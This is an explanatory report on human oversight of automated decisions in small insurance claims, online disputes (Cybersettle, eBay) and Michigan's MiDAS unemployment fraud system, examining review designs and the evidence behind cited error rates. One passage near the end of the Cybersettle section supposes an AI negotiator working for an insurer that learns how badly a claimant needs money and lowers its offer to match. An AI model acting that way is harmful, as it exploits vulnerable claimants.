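# Human review of automated decisions in small legal claims and insurance settlements

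## Small claims in large numbers, and where a person can decide

Human review of automated decisions means that a person approves, checks or can reverse a decision software has made on a claim. It comes up wherever an organisation handles many similar small claims. Insurers pay for household losses, benefit agencies assess entitlements and overpayments, online marketplaces refund buyers, and courts and arbitration bodies rule on unpaid bills. Software now makes or drafts many of these decisions. Whether a person should also review them, and which ones, depends on the mistakes the software makes and how the decision affects the claimant.

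Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* uses an ordinary claim to describe a system the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025. A storm cuts the power to the Adelaide home of an imagined customer called Laura for 20 hours, and AUD 250 worth of food goes bad. She files a claim online. One program checks that her policy covers food spoilage in severe weather, another looks for a weather event that matches the claim, another looks for signs of fraud, and another works out the payment. A last program summarises all this for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Less than five minutes pass between Laura's filing and the employee's review.

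Real claims are more complicated. University of Maryland Extension advises households to record how long the power was off, photograph the food before throwing it away and have receipts ready. The customer also bears the first part of any loss, called the deductible (the "excess" in Britain). In an example from Economical, a Canadian insurer, a customer with a $1,000 deductible who loses $200 of food gets nothing, and one who loses $2,000 gets $1,000.

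These claims tend to go wrong over evidence. *DRN-5861217*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that resolves complaints against financial firms, concerns a Mr S, who said that a power cut in March 2025 had thawed his freezer and cost him around £200. His insurer asked whether his photos showed the defrosted food or its replacement, because the dates stored in the image files did not fit the claim. He complained instead of answering in full, and the claim stalled. The ombudsman sided with the insurer, explaining that a customer must first show, within reason, that an insured event caused a loss. The insurer must then either pay or show that a policy term lets it refuse or pay less.

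A claim can also fail because of how it is valued. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6055310*, Ms A claimed thousands of pounds for food, much of which she said she had bought abroad for cash. Her insurer, Aviva, accepted only the items with receipts and questioned whether the rest would have fitted in her fridge freezer. The amount it accepted was very close to her excess, so she stood to receive almost nothing.

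### Small for whom

A single storm can produce thousands of claims like Laura's. According to Suncorp's *Beyond the event* (2025), the Australian insurer received 31,140 claims in the two months after ex-Tropical Cyclone Alfred, more than 9,730 of them for food spoilage. On 10 March 2025, customers lodged over 2,080 more claims than the day before, and more than 400 employees from across the business volunteered to help. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurer update on ex-TC Alfred* (2025) put the industry total at 63,600 claims by 17 March. Straight-through processing, which means handling a claim from filing to payment with no human step, is attractive during such a surge.

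Such cases are usually called "high-volume, low-value", a term that is hard to define. In 2012 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, confirmed that a working group on online dispute resolution should deal with cross-border transactions of this kind. The group later struck "high-volume" from the preamble of its draft rules. *"Low-Value, High-Volume" Disputes* (2014), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, recounts that delegates pointed out that a person with one dispute has no reason to care whether it is one of many. The delegates also could not agree on whether to define "low-value", since the figure would change over time and differ between countries. UNCITRAL's non-binding *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016) describe the contracts they cover only as low-value.

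The terms "high-volume" and "low-value" remain useful if volume refers to the payer's side and value to the claimant's. Claims are high-volume when the payer receives so many similar ones that it decides them by routine. They are low-value when the money and time the claimant would need to go to court outweigh the sum at stake. That threshold varies between claimants. Slaw estimated that in Quebec's small claims court, where most people represent themselves, fees, transport and time off work made it pointless to sue for less than a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, depending on who was suing.

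So a low-value claim can still matter a great deal to the person making it. AUD 250 is negligible to Allianz, which reported total business volume of 186.9 billion euros for 2025, but it may be a week's food for a household. People on good salaries can accept a loss like that to avoid the trouble of disputing it, which people on the minimum wage often can't afford to do. Small underpayments can also add up to a large gain for the insurer. If a faulty rule had underpaid each of Suncorp's 9,730 food claims by $50, hardly anyone would have sued and the insurer would have kept $486,500.

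### Four kinds of decision

An agreed settlement binds the parties because both accept it. Nobody has to establish what happened, and software can match two offers without judging anything. The only clear error would be one side agreeing to something it did not understand.

When an insurer pays a claim under a policy, it is carrying out a contract. If it pays too much, it bears the loss or tries to get the money back. If it pays too little, the customer can usually still dispute the amount.

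Adverse decisions are those that go against the claimant, including refusals, reduced payments and fraud findings. They leave it to the claimant to challenge the outcome. A fraud finding can also do damage far beyond the sum in dispute, because it is an accusation.

A binding ruling by a court or arbitrator ends the dispute whether or not the loser agrees, and the winner can enforce it. The ombudsman falls between these categories, since Mr S was free to reject the decision in his case.

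An outcome can also be part payment and part refusal. Ms A's offer was formally a payment, though in substance it was mostly a refusal. An insurer that promised human review of "refusals" could leave her out if its software labelled the case a payment.

### Where the person stands

What a reviewer can find depends on whether an error is isolated or systematic, and whether it leads to an overpayment or a wrongful refusal. An isolated error, such as a misread receipt, affects one case, while a systematic error, such as a wrong rule or missing data, produces the same mistake in many. If the weather data omit one suburb's power cut, every honest claimant in that suburb looks doubtful. The payer has good reason to look for overpayments, but wrongful refusals cost it nothing unless someone complains, and the claimants affected may not know that anything went wrong.

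The most demanding arrangement puts a human in the loop, so no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a gate. A reviewer is in the loop if no decision comes out when they do nothing, however routine the sign-off has become. Someone who reads each file can catch isolated errors in both directions and correct them by overriding the software's recommendation. Systematic errors are harder to see, because the twentieth refusal from the same suburb looks reasonable on its own and may well go to a different employee from the first nineteen. A reviewer who reads only a summary, as Laura's might, also misses whatever the summary leaves out.

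A person who reads every file may still not exercise judgment on each one. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. Another is nominal review, in which a person formally approves a decision without the time, information or authority to change it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two cases. In Poland, employment advisers could in theory override the software that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), a computer compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and raised debts from the discrepancies. Many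 of the staff formally responsible for checking the debt notices worked under targets that rewarded volume and passed the notices on without proper review.

Exception routing saves most of that labour by sending only some cases to a person, such as those that are uncertain, costly or about to be refused. The errors it catches depend on the routing rule. Sending every refusal to a person protects claimants from wrongful refusal but lets overpayments through. Sending only cases with a low confidence score misses wrong decisions with high scores, which often include systematic errors. The EDPS warns that software will not necessarily refer an unusual case to a person unless its designers have built in a mechanism for doing so. Its example is a benefits system that should alert an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared.

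With a human on the loop, software decides and a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux call this a switch, because decisions continue unless someone intervenes. A person who monitors totals can readily notice, for example, that refusals in one suburb have tripled within days. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that this person have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal. However, isolated errors are hard to see in totals, and a fault present from the first day doesn't appear as a change. Monitoring also relies on people staying alert while nothing happens, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies as its weak point.

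Unlike the other positions, an appeal involves a person who knows the facts and has a motive to dispute the result. Someone hearing an appeal can therefore catch a wrongful refusal that looked correct on file. But nobody appeals against being overpaid, and many people who lose a small sum never appeal. Mr S did persist, and the ombudsman gave him until 5 May 2026 to accept or reject the decision, more than a year after his freezer thawed.

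Figures from appeals are easy to misread for the same reason. The reversal rate is the share of re-examined decisions that were changed. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 20 people appeal and 12 win, which makes the reversal rate 60%. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate among the 1,000 refusals could be anything from 1.2%, if those 12 were the only mistakes, to 99.2%, if all 980 unexamined refusals were also wrong. The two rates match only if the re-examined cases are representative and the second decisions are correct.

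An audit sample avoids the first of those problems. An auditor draws decided cases at random and re-examines them to estimate how often the system errs, so the sample also covers overpayments and refusals that nobody contested. Detecting rare faults takes a large sample. A sample of 300 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 1 claim in 100, but only about a 26% chance if the fault affects 1 in 1,000. The sample will also contain few cases of any rare outcome. If the system refuses 3% of claims, 300 files will include around nine refusals. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for samples that contain both positive and negative outcomes. An auditor who draws the two groups separately must then weight each by its true share to get an overall error rate. Auditing does not help a claimant whose file isn't sampled, and even when a file is sampled, the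 correction comes after the decision has taken effect.

An organisation can combine these positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends doing so according to the stakes, with individual approval for claims that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

### The arguments, put as claims to test

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons lawmakers might want a person involved in an automated decision, and criticizes them for rarely saying which one they have in mind. Four of these reasons matter most for small claims.

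The first is accuracy, meaning that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Testing this requires decisions made with and without review, and an independent way of knowing which were right. Much of the industry's evidence is about something else. Connor Atchison, whose company Wisedocs sells document-review software for claims, reported on CLM, a site for claims professionals, that trust in AI among those with a clear opinion rose from 16% to 60% once people validated its output. This vendor survey measured confidence, which can rise without any decision improving.

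Allianz says of its food claims that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional." Naming a human decider is supposed to make someone who could have prevented a mistake answer for it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this: these arrangements often fail for causes outside the reviewer's control, so blaming the reviewer amounts to scapegoating. Testing the claim means checking, when a decision turns out to be wrong, who bore the consequences and whether that person could have stopped it.

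A hearing is valuable for a different reason. People may be owed a chance to explain their side, before the decision takes effect, to someone who can understand it and act on it, even if the result stays the same. Claimants don't get that chance when an employee approves the decision out of their sight and never contacts them. The cases can show whether claimants had the chance and whether they wanted it.

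The last argument for human control is that claimants whom software has wronged can get the decision changed afterwards if a person with the authority to override it will reopen the case. Testing this claim requires knowing how many people appealed, how long it took them and what happened to those who didn't, because a right of appeal on paper does not establish it.

The first objection to human review is its cost. A review takes roughly as long for a $50 claim as for a $5,000 one, so below some amount, reviewing claims costs more than the errors it prevents. That threshold depends on the minutes spent per case, the error rate and whose losses count.

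Delay harms claimants. Allianz says that food claims used to take four days or more, because its staff were busy with more serious damage, and now take a day or even hours. A person still approved every payment after the change, so the improvement does not by itself show that human approval is slow. The objection to human approval is that claims pile up waiting for a reviewer during a surge, and that the wait harms honest claimants more than the occasional error would.

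Two employees may also decide the same facts differently. *CX17036 Case Summary*, which concerns flood claims much larger than Laura's, records a sanction against Allianz in Australia for failing to consider the outcomes at neighbouring properties and lacking effective controls against inconsistent decisions. Allianz had to pay $50,000 to charity. Software that applies one rule to everyone avoids this particular unfairness, but if the rule is wrong, it will be wrong for everyone. Studies could test the claim that human review adds more variation between similar cases than it removes error.

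The most awkward objection for supporters of human control is that it can give false reassurance. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers for offering a "human in the loop" as a comfort without examining what that person can actually do. The EDPS adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its faults. If that is right, a reviewer who changes nothing leaves claimants worse off than no reviewer would, because the system has been tested less. Evidence for this would be a fault that lasted longer, or passed with less testing, because someone was supposed to be checking.

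## Settlement by consent without a human decider on Cybersettle and eBay

Some claims can end without anyone deciding who is right, because the two sides agree on a sum. Cybersettle, an online service, began settling insurance claims this way in 1998. People chose the figures, software compared them, and nobody had to approve the result. Around midnight on 25 February 2004, a lawyer at home used it to settle a claim against New York City. *New York City Settling Claims Via The Web* (PropertyCasualty360, 2004) reports that Heriberto Barbot, the city's deputy comptroller for claims, was delighted that the system would work "even when we're not here."

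### Double-blind bidding

Both sides of an injury claim have reason to hide the sum they would accept. A New York City official told Government Technology that the city had been reluctant to name its top figure before a lawsuit, because if talks failed, that figure would become the starting point in court. Double-blind bidding removes this risk because neither side can see the figures the other enters.

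Under Cybersettle's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* (Burchetta and Brofman, 2007), the insurer enters up to three offers. The claimant, or more often the claimant's lawyer, agrees in advance to be bound by any settlement and enters up to three demands, typically within 30 days. The program compares the first demand with the first offer, then the second pair, then the third.

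If the offer equals or exceeds the demand, the claim settles at the demand. If the offer is lower, the claim settles at the midpoint between the two, provided the offer is at least 70% of the demand or the gap is under $5,000. Otherwise that round fails. The 70% and $5,000 thresholds are the patent's examples. Each insurer could have its own terms, which the claimant accepted before bidding.

The first three rows below come from an example in the patent. The last row shows what would have happened if the insurer had repeated its second offer.

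| Round | Demand | Offer | Offer as share of demand | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19,000 | $4,500 | 24% | $14,500 | No deal |
| 2 | $14,000 | $6,500 | 46% | $7,500 | No deal |
| 3 | $12,000 | $8,000 | 67% | $4,000 | Settles at $10,000 |
| 3, with the offer unchanged | $12,000 | $6,500 | 54% | $5,500 | No deal |

If the last round ends without a settlement, the figures expire without either side seeing the other's, and the claimant can still negotiate or sue. A claim can go unsettled even if the claimant would have accepted $8,000 and the insurer would have paid it, because the program compares only the figures they enter.

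The program preferably receives no information about the facts, the law or the injuries, so the result depends partly on how well each side guesses. If the offer is $70,000, a demand for $70,000 settles at that amount, a demand for $100,000 settles at $85,000, and a demand for $101,000 produces no settlement. The example margins would also work badly for very small claims. A demand for $4,000 against an offer of $100 would settle at $2,050 because the gap is under $5,000, and claimants would soon learn to ask for more.

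### From agreement to a ruling on eBay

Cybersettle could leave a claim unsettled, but the online marketplace eBay wanted every complaint to reach an outcome. In 2003 it hired Colin Rule to build a system for this. Rule's *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017) puts the average dispute value at $100 and explains that eBay could not rely on agreement alone, because a seller who has already been paid for a faulty item gains by refusing to negotiate. Even 1,000 human mediators could not have handled the tens of millions of cases a year.

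The process began with a form that asked the buyer what had gone wrong. Most complaints were that an item had never arrived or did not match its description. Some ended at this stage. For example, if a buyer started to worry after four days, eBay could explain that parcels from that seller's area took seven days on average.

Buyer and seller then negotiated through eBay's messaging system. Rule's team had found that a hostile first message usually soured the whole exchange, so software wrote the buyer's opening message from the answers on the form. The buyer had no free-text box at that point, although the seller could reply freely. This probably helped people reach agreement, but it also kept buyers from starting with their own account of the problem, which a hearing is partly meant to allow.

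Either party could move the case to the last stage, where eBay decided it. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes the timetable for buyers' claims. If direct contact had not solved the problem within three business days, the buyer could escalate it to eBay's staff, who would answer within 48 hours. The buyer could recover at most the purchase price and the original shipping. If a phone's faulty battery set fire to the house, eBay would refund the phone, and the buyer would have to go to court over the fire damage.

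In ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), eBay confirmed that algorithms, rather than staff, decided some of these cases if they met specific criteria. ChannelX thought this reasonable for clear-cut cases, such as a sale with no tracking number, but less so for ambiguous ones. Whether staff or an algorithm decided, the losing party received a ruling, so this last stage did not depend on both sides agreeing to the outcome.

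### Where 60 million and 90% come from

Accounts of eBay's system often repeat two figures, 60 million disputes a year and 90% resolved without staff. Both appear in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), the slides for a talk Rule gave in Washington as director of online dispute resolution for eBay and its payment company, PayPal. One slide reads "More than 60 million disputes per year" and "90% resolved entirely by software," but does not define "resolved."

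Later citations of the first figure are circular. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, repeated it without a source in *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015). BBC News took it from the council, and Rule's 2017 article cites the BBC. The figure therefore goes back to the company, and none of these sources counted the disputes independently. Koulu's *Law, Technology and Dispute Resolution* (2018) is more careful, writing that eBay "is claimed to handle" about that many.

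The figure is also old. Del Duca and colleagues still gave "over 60 million" disputes in 2014, while reporting that transactions on the site were growing by about 13% a year. If disputes had grown at that rate since 2010, there would have been about 98 million by 2014.

Much of the automated volume behind the 90% figure came from a process in which sellers reported buyers who had won an auction and not paid. According to Del Duca and colleagues, this process handled tens of millions of cases a year with no staff except on some appeals. Ninety percent of 60 million is 54 million, so these cases may account for much of the total. PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes* repeats the 90% as the share of disputes handled with no human involved, which could wrongly suggest that software was judging nine out of ten contested claims.

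An unpaid-item case could end with the buyer paying, both sides cancelling the sale, or the seller giving the buyer a "strike." The seller could give a strike if the buyer never replied, and a buyer who collected too many strikes too quickly lost the account. All three outcomes closed the case without staff, and "resolved" can't safely be taken to mean more than that here. According to the slide, most cases ended amicably, but it gives no figure for how many ended correctly.

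Software automatically granted every buyer's first appeal against a strike, though buyers did not know this, and a person read only later appeals. Rule reports that 98% of appeals concerned a first strike, which left a few thousand a year for staff. Granting first appeals automatically took less staff time than reviewing them and cancelled wrongful strikes along with deserved ones, but only for buyers who appealed. The resulting 100% reversal rate on first appeals does not show how many of those strikes were mistaken.

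### When consent can replace review

The argument for doing without a reviewer is strongest in Cybersettle's original market. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that the service's users included more than 100,000 attorneys and 10,000 claims adjusters, so both sides usually had a professional who could value the claim. A reviewer who wanted to overrule a settlement would have to know the claim better than the claimant's own lawyer did. Refusing to settle did little harm to either side, because failed bids stayed secret and the claimant could still sue. Refusal was also common, since Claims Journal (2004) reported in December that claimants' attorneys took part in almost half of the offers their opponents started, so slightly more than half got no response.

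Under the patent's basic rule, when the insurer's offer exceeds the claimant's demand, the claim settles at the demand and the insurer keeps the whole difference. Suppose the insurer has entered $10,000 and a claimant with an urgent repair bill asks for $6,000. The claim settles at $6,000, the insurer keeps the other $4,000, and the claimant never finds out it was on offer.

A claimant who doesn't know what the claim is worth can lose money in the same way. Burchetta and Brofman allow people to take part without a lawyer, and they propose showing users what similar claims have settled for, sorted by court or region. That would help more than a review after the bids had crossed, when the reviewer would see two willing parties. A person can help here only before the claimant names a figure.

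Insurers also bargain far more often than claimants do. An insurer can learn from thousands of rounds which offers tend to succeed, and it can propose the margins, whereas most claimants have three attempts and no experience. Rule saw the same imbalance on eBay, where sellers return repeatedly and have more resources than buyers. He concluded that the system's designers had to compensate for this imbalance, which consent alone doesn't do.

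New York City's average settlements don't show whether claimants who used Cybersettle got a fair amount. The New York City Comptroller's *Claims Report* for fiscal year 2004 records more than 1,000 claims settled through Cybersettle since February 2004, at an average of $11,362, and a saving of about $15 million. It also gives an average settlement of $26,658 for litigated injury claims, compared with $8,808 for similar claims settled before litigation. The office may have calculated the saving by subtracting the Cybersettle average from the litigated one and multiplying by 1,000, which gives $15.3 million. If so, the saving is money that claimants would otherwise have received. Those claimants may still have been better off, because litigation would have meant legal fees and a long wait. Claims that settle early may also be weaker than those that are litigated.

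Consent on eBay was weaker from the start. Buyers and sellers accepted the platform's rules by using it, usually long before they had a dispute. The money-back guarantee also barred buyers from pursuing the same claim through PayPal's protection program or their card company. Buyers could still sue, but few people would do that for $100.

Defenders of these systems can answer that the human alternative is often useless. The Civil Justice Council judged the courts of England and Wales too costly, slow and complex for low-value claims, especially for people without a lawyer. Rule found it hard to imagine anyone paying even a $30 fee to resolve a $50 dispute. For a claimant who would otherwise give up, a quick, rough settlement may be the best protection available.

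Some evidence suggests that people care about speed. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, used company data on several hundred thousand accounts to compare buyers' spending in the three months before and after a given month. Spending rose to about 108% of its earlier level among buyers who filed no dispute, 114% among those who filed one, and 117% among those who reached an agreement with the seller. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending more than buyers who filed none. Only buyers whose cases took longer than six weeks had a lower percentage than those who filed none.

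The disputes were not randomly assigned, however, so buyers who already used the site more may have been more likely to file. Continued spending is also a poor test of justice, because a buyer who wrongly lost a case and kept shopping would count as a success.

Speed matters, but achieving it does not always require leaving people out. eBay promised staff decisions on escalated claims within 48 hours, which was possible because the questions were narrow and the remedy was capped. Settlement without a human decider should be compared with quick human decisions of this kind, because a lawsuit that nobody would bring is too low a standard.

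### Where the methods went

Other companies took up blind bidding. In November 2006, a federal court in New Jersey ruled that one of them, National Arbitration Forum, had infringed Cybersettle's patent with an online system for no-fault car insurance disputes. An appeals court vacated that judgment the following July and sent the infringement question back to the lower court (Daly, 2007, *CAFC Revives Cybersettle's Patent Suit*).

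Minute Mediator sells a similar service to lawyers. Each side pays $99 for a 30-minute session and enters three amounts. A case that settles for more than $15,000 also incurs a $1,000 success fee. According to the company, its software splits the difference when the offer exceeds the demand, so the claimant who asked for $6,000 against an offer of $10,000 would get $8,000. This rule is fairer than the one in Cybersettle's patent, but the session fee would use up nearly half of a $200 food claim.

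eBay's approach had more influence on plans for public courts. Rule wrote in 2017 that the unpaid-item process was still running on largely its original design. The Civil Justice Council had by then proposed an online court with similar stages, in which software would help people understand their problem, facilitators and some automated negotiation would help them settle, and judges would decide the remaining cases. Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, agreed that the courts might learn from eBay but warned against forcing online systems on the public at the expense of their legal rights.

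Copying eBay's dispute website is not enough to reproduce its volume of cases. In February 2016, the European Union opened a platform that sent consumers' complaints about online traders to national dispute bodies. Koulu counted just over 46,000 complaints, which she found surprisingly few for a market of 500 million consumers. One likely reason is that the platform could only pass complaints on, while eBay could refund buyers and suspend accounts.

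Burchetta and Brofman also describe a "facilitator," a person or computer that uses generic statements to bring the two sides closer together and preferably does not see their bids for later rounds. Current AI systems could do much more, such as argue with a claimant about what the claim is worth. There is little public evidence of AI negotiators settling small claims in 2025 and 2026. The move towards AI-assisted arbitration, where the parties opt in to a process that will decide the case for them, is better documented. An AI negotiator working for an insurer would need stricter limits than Cybersettle's software did, because it could find out how badly a claimant needs the money and lower the offer to match.

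## Michigan's automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance

A finding of fraud depends on what a person did and intended, whereas blind bidding can settle a claim without anyone establishing what happened. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency nevertheless automated such findings. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could flag a claim, issue a finding of fraud, add a penalty and start collecting the money without an employee looking at the case.

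The agency wanted the system to save work, reduce fraud and raise revenue. Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that Michigan's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3% in the recession and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought a fraud finding was too hard on claimants. FAST Enterprises built the software around rules the agency supplied.

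### From a wage report to a seized tax refund

MiDAS began by matching the wages that employers reported each quarter against the benefits people had claimed. If it had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $6,500, which averages $500 a week, so she appears to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no earnings. The same thing could happen to anyone who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest.

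A likely example appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants. The agency recorded that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and that it had overpaid her $362 each week. That came to $4,706 over 13 weeks, and the agency added a penalty of $18,824.

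After flagging a discrepancy, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If they didn't reply, the agency's rules required a finding that they had deliberately misled it. Some multiple-choice answers also triggered a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated that any false statement was unintentional. An opinion in the same lawsuit, Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, explains that for a finding of fraud, Michigan law required an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission that caused an overpayment. MiDAS had no programming to determine intent.

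The system usually issued its findings at night. In the file of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants, decisions completed within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. are labeled "batch", the term for a step taken by the computer. MiDAS then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the state seized their tax refunds and then part of their wages. It collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk this way.

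CSG had recommended a different design, in which the software would suggest a decision and an examiner would review it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a suggestion but not to accept it, so overriding the software would have taken more work than agreeing with it.

### Defective notices and missing records

Many claimants had no real chance to answer the accusation. The agency's new questionnaire left out the facts behind its suspicion and did not warn that silence would lead to a fraud finding. After making a finding, the agency sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither notice explained why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally or mentioned that people with good cause could appeal late.

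People often didn't see the notices because the agency posted them to online accounts they had stopped checking once their benefits ended, or mailed them to old addresses. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address in December 2014, after the post office had returned one notice as undeliverable. The agency never sent the questionnaire again, but it issued another fraud finding in January. Davison testified that she learned of the accusation when the government took her tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

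The claimants were sometimes partly at fault. They had agreed to keep their addresses current or monitor their accounts, and one of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted deleting the agency's emails. Mendyk conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but called it a mistake. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later held, in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, that the forms were insufficient to inform claimants that they were accused of fraud. He left it to a trial to determine how much this had affected each claimant.

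MiDAS also lacked records that claimants had already supplied. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a 2017 reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, found signs that the agency had failed to import some data from its 30-year-old mainframe and had corrupted or lost other data. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. When claimants mailed or faxed documents, employees scanned them into a separate system that MiDAS could not read.

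Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, truthfully reported that he quit his job in August 2013. The agency denied him benefits because he had quit, and MiDAS later found that he had committed fraud, which made no sense if it had his report. At his hearing, the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. The fault could also cause overpayments. Gregory Saltzman received benefits for months although he had not registered for work, because the system did not detect the omission when he opened a new claim. The agency then accused him of fraud. A judge wrote that its evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter."

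A person reading the same files might not have done better than the automated system. CSG reported in May 2014 that two employees were working on earnings cases converted from the old system, and that the source documents were often no longer available. The employees would have had to contact the claimant or employer to find out what had happened.

### Where the 93% comes from

The error rate most often cited for MiDAS is 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it in December 2016, when the agency had re-examined only some of its cases. The rate is based on the agency's review of 22,427 findings made by the computer alone, of which it overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017).

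The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished re-examining 62,784 unappealed fraud findings in August 2017, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

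These figures and two others that people may confuse with them describe different sets of cases.

| Cases | Number | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of computer-made findings, reported December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim batch with some staff involvement, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All unappealed computer-made findings, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| All unappealed findings referred to an investigator, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |
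| Decisions by judges on appeals, year to September 2016 | Not given | 41% |

The 93% reversal rate in the first batch was unusually high. If that whole batch was among the 40,195 computer-made findings in the final count, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the other computer-made findings. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* nonetheless applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, including those that went to investigators. At that rate, the final review would have reversed around 58,000 findings, some 14,000 more than it did.

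Even the correct figure of 85% is alarming. But it is a reversal rate, so how well it measures error depends on why the agency reversed its findings.

### What the investigators' lower figure proves

The Michigan data can't show that sending a case to an investigator roughly halved the chance of a wrong finding, from 85% to 44%, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. Investigators may have received more cases with strong evidence, or more claimants who had answered the questionnaire. In either situation, their findings would have been wrong less often even if the investigators had contributed nothing. If they received the hardest cases, the figures understate their contribution.

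Cases decided by software alone are also hard to separate from those involving staff. In May 2017, the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but its final tally contained only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. In the lawsuit, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, although her file attributed the decisive steps to "batch." An employee's name could appear on a file because they had opened the case or typed in the claimant's answers, even if software had made the decision.

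Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, MiDAS often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud and added a penalty. That error was still serious, because a fourfold penalty raised the debt of someone overpaid $5,000 by mistake to $25,000. The agency had an interest in this explanation, since it makes the original suspicion look reasonable.

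The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for 14,454 fraud findings that had some staff involvement. The agency reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice, so the agency withdrew such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had not shown that they were overpaid, let alone that they had lied.

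The 72% figure is the most useful evidence in the review about what the investigators added. It represents about 4,950 cases in which staff involvement had not prevented the agency from relying on the same faulty rule as the computer. The court found that employees could make fraud findings using the agency's logic trees, the same branching rules that MiDAS followed, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. An employee who applied them faithfully would reach the wrong answer without trusting the software at all, so the errors were not necessarily due to automation bias. A second employee would have reached the same answer, and requiring staff approval for every case would have slowed the mistakes without correcting them. Only someone with the authority to question the rule could have fixed the problem, but re-examining even ten random findings would very probably have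 exposed so common a fault, provided the auditor did not apply the same rule.

In 15% of the reversed cases, or about 1,030, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision and was in the file. An investigator may catch such errors by phoning the claimant, but not by only checking that the computer followed its instructions.

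In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of the cases they heard. That is close to the investigators' 44%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The judges' figure covers cases that people chose to appeal, is not limited to fraud, and includes decisions the judges modified rather than reversed. That year also began after the agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings. The agency pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it never had.

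Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%, and nobody appealed the other 62,784. Without the later review, those findings would have stood, including the 44,000 that the agency was unwilling to defend.

### Who answered for the errors

Judges cited missing records in the April 2014 decision clearing Kester and in others that spring and summer. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but MiDAS kept issuing automatic findings for another 15 months. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded."

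Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, had the authority to change the system, and its fraud forms named her as the person who had authorized them. She ordered the automatic findings to stop in August 2015, after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official wrote that an automated system may not make a fraud determination, and she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The Department of Labor formally found a violation that November.

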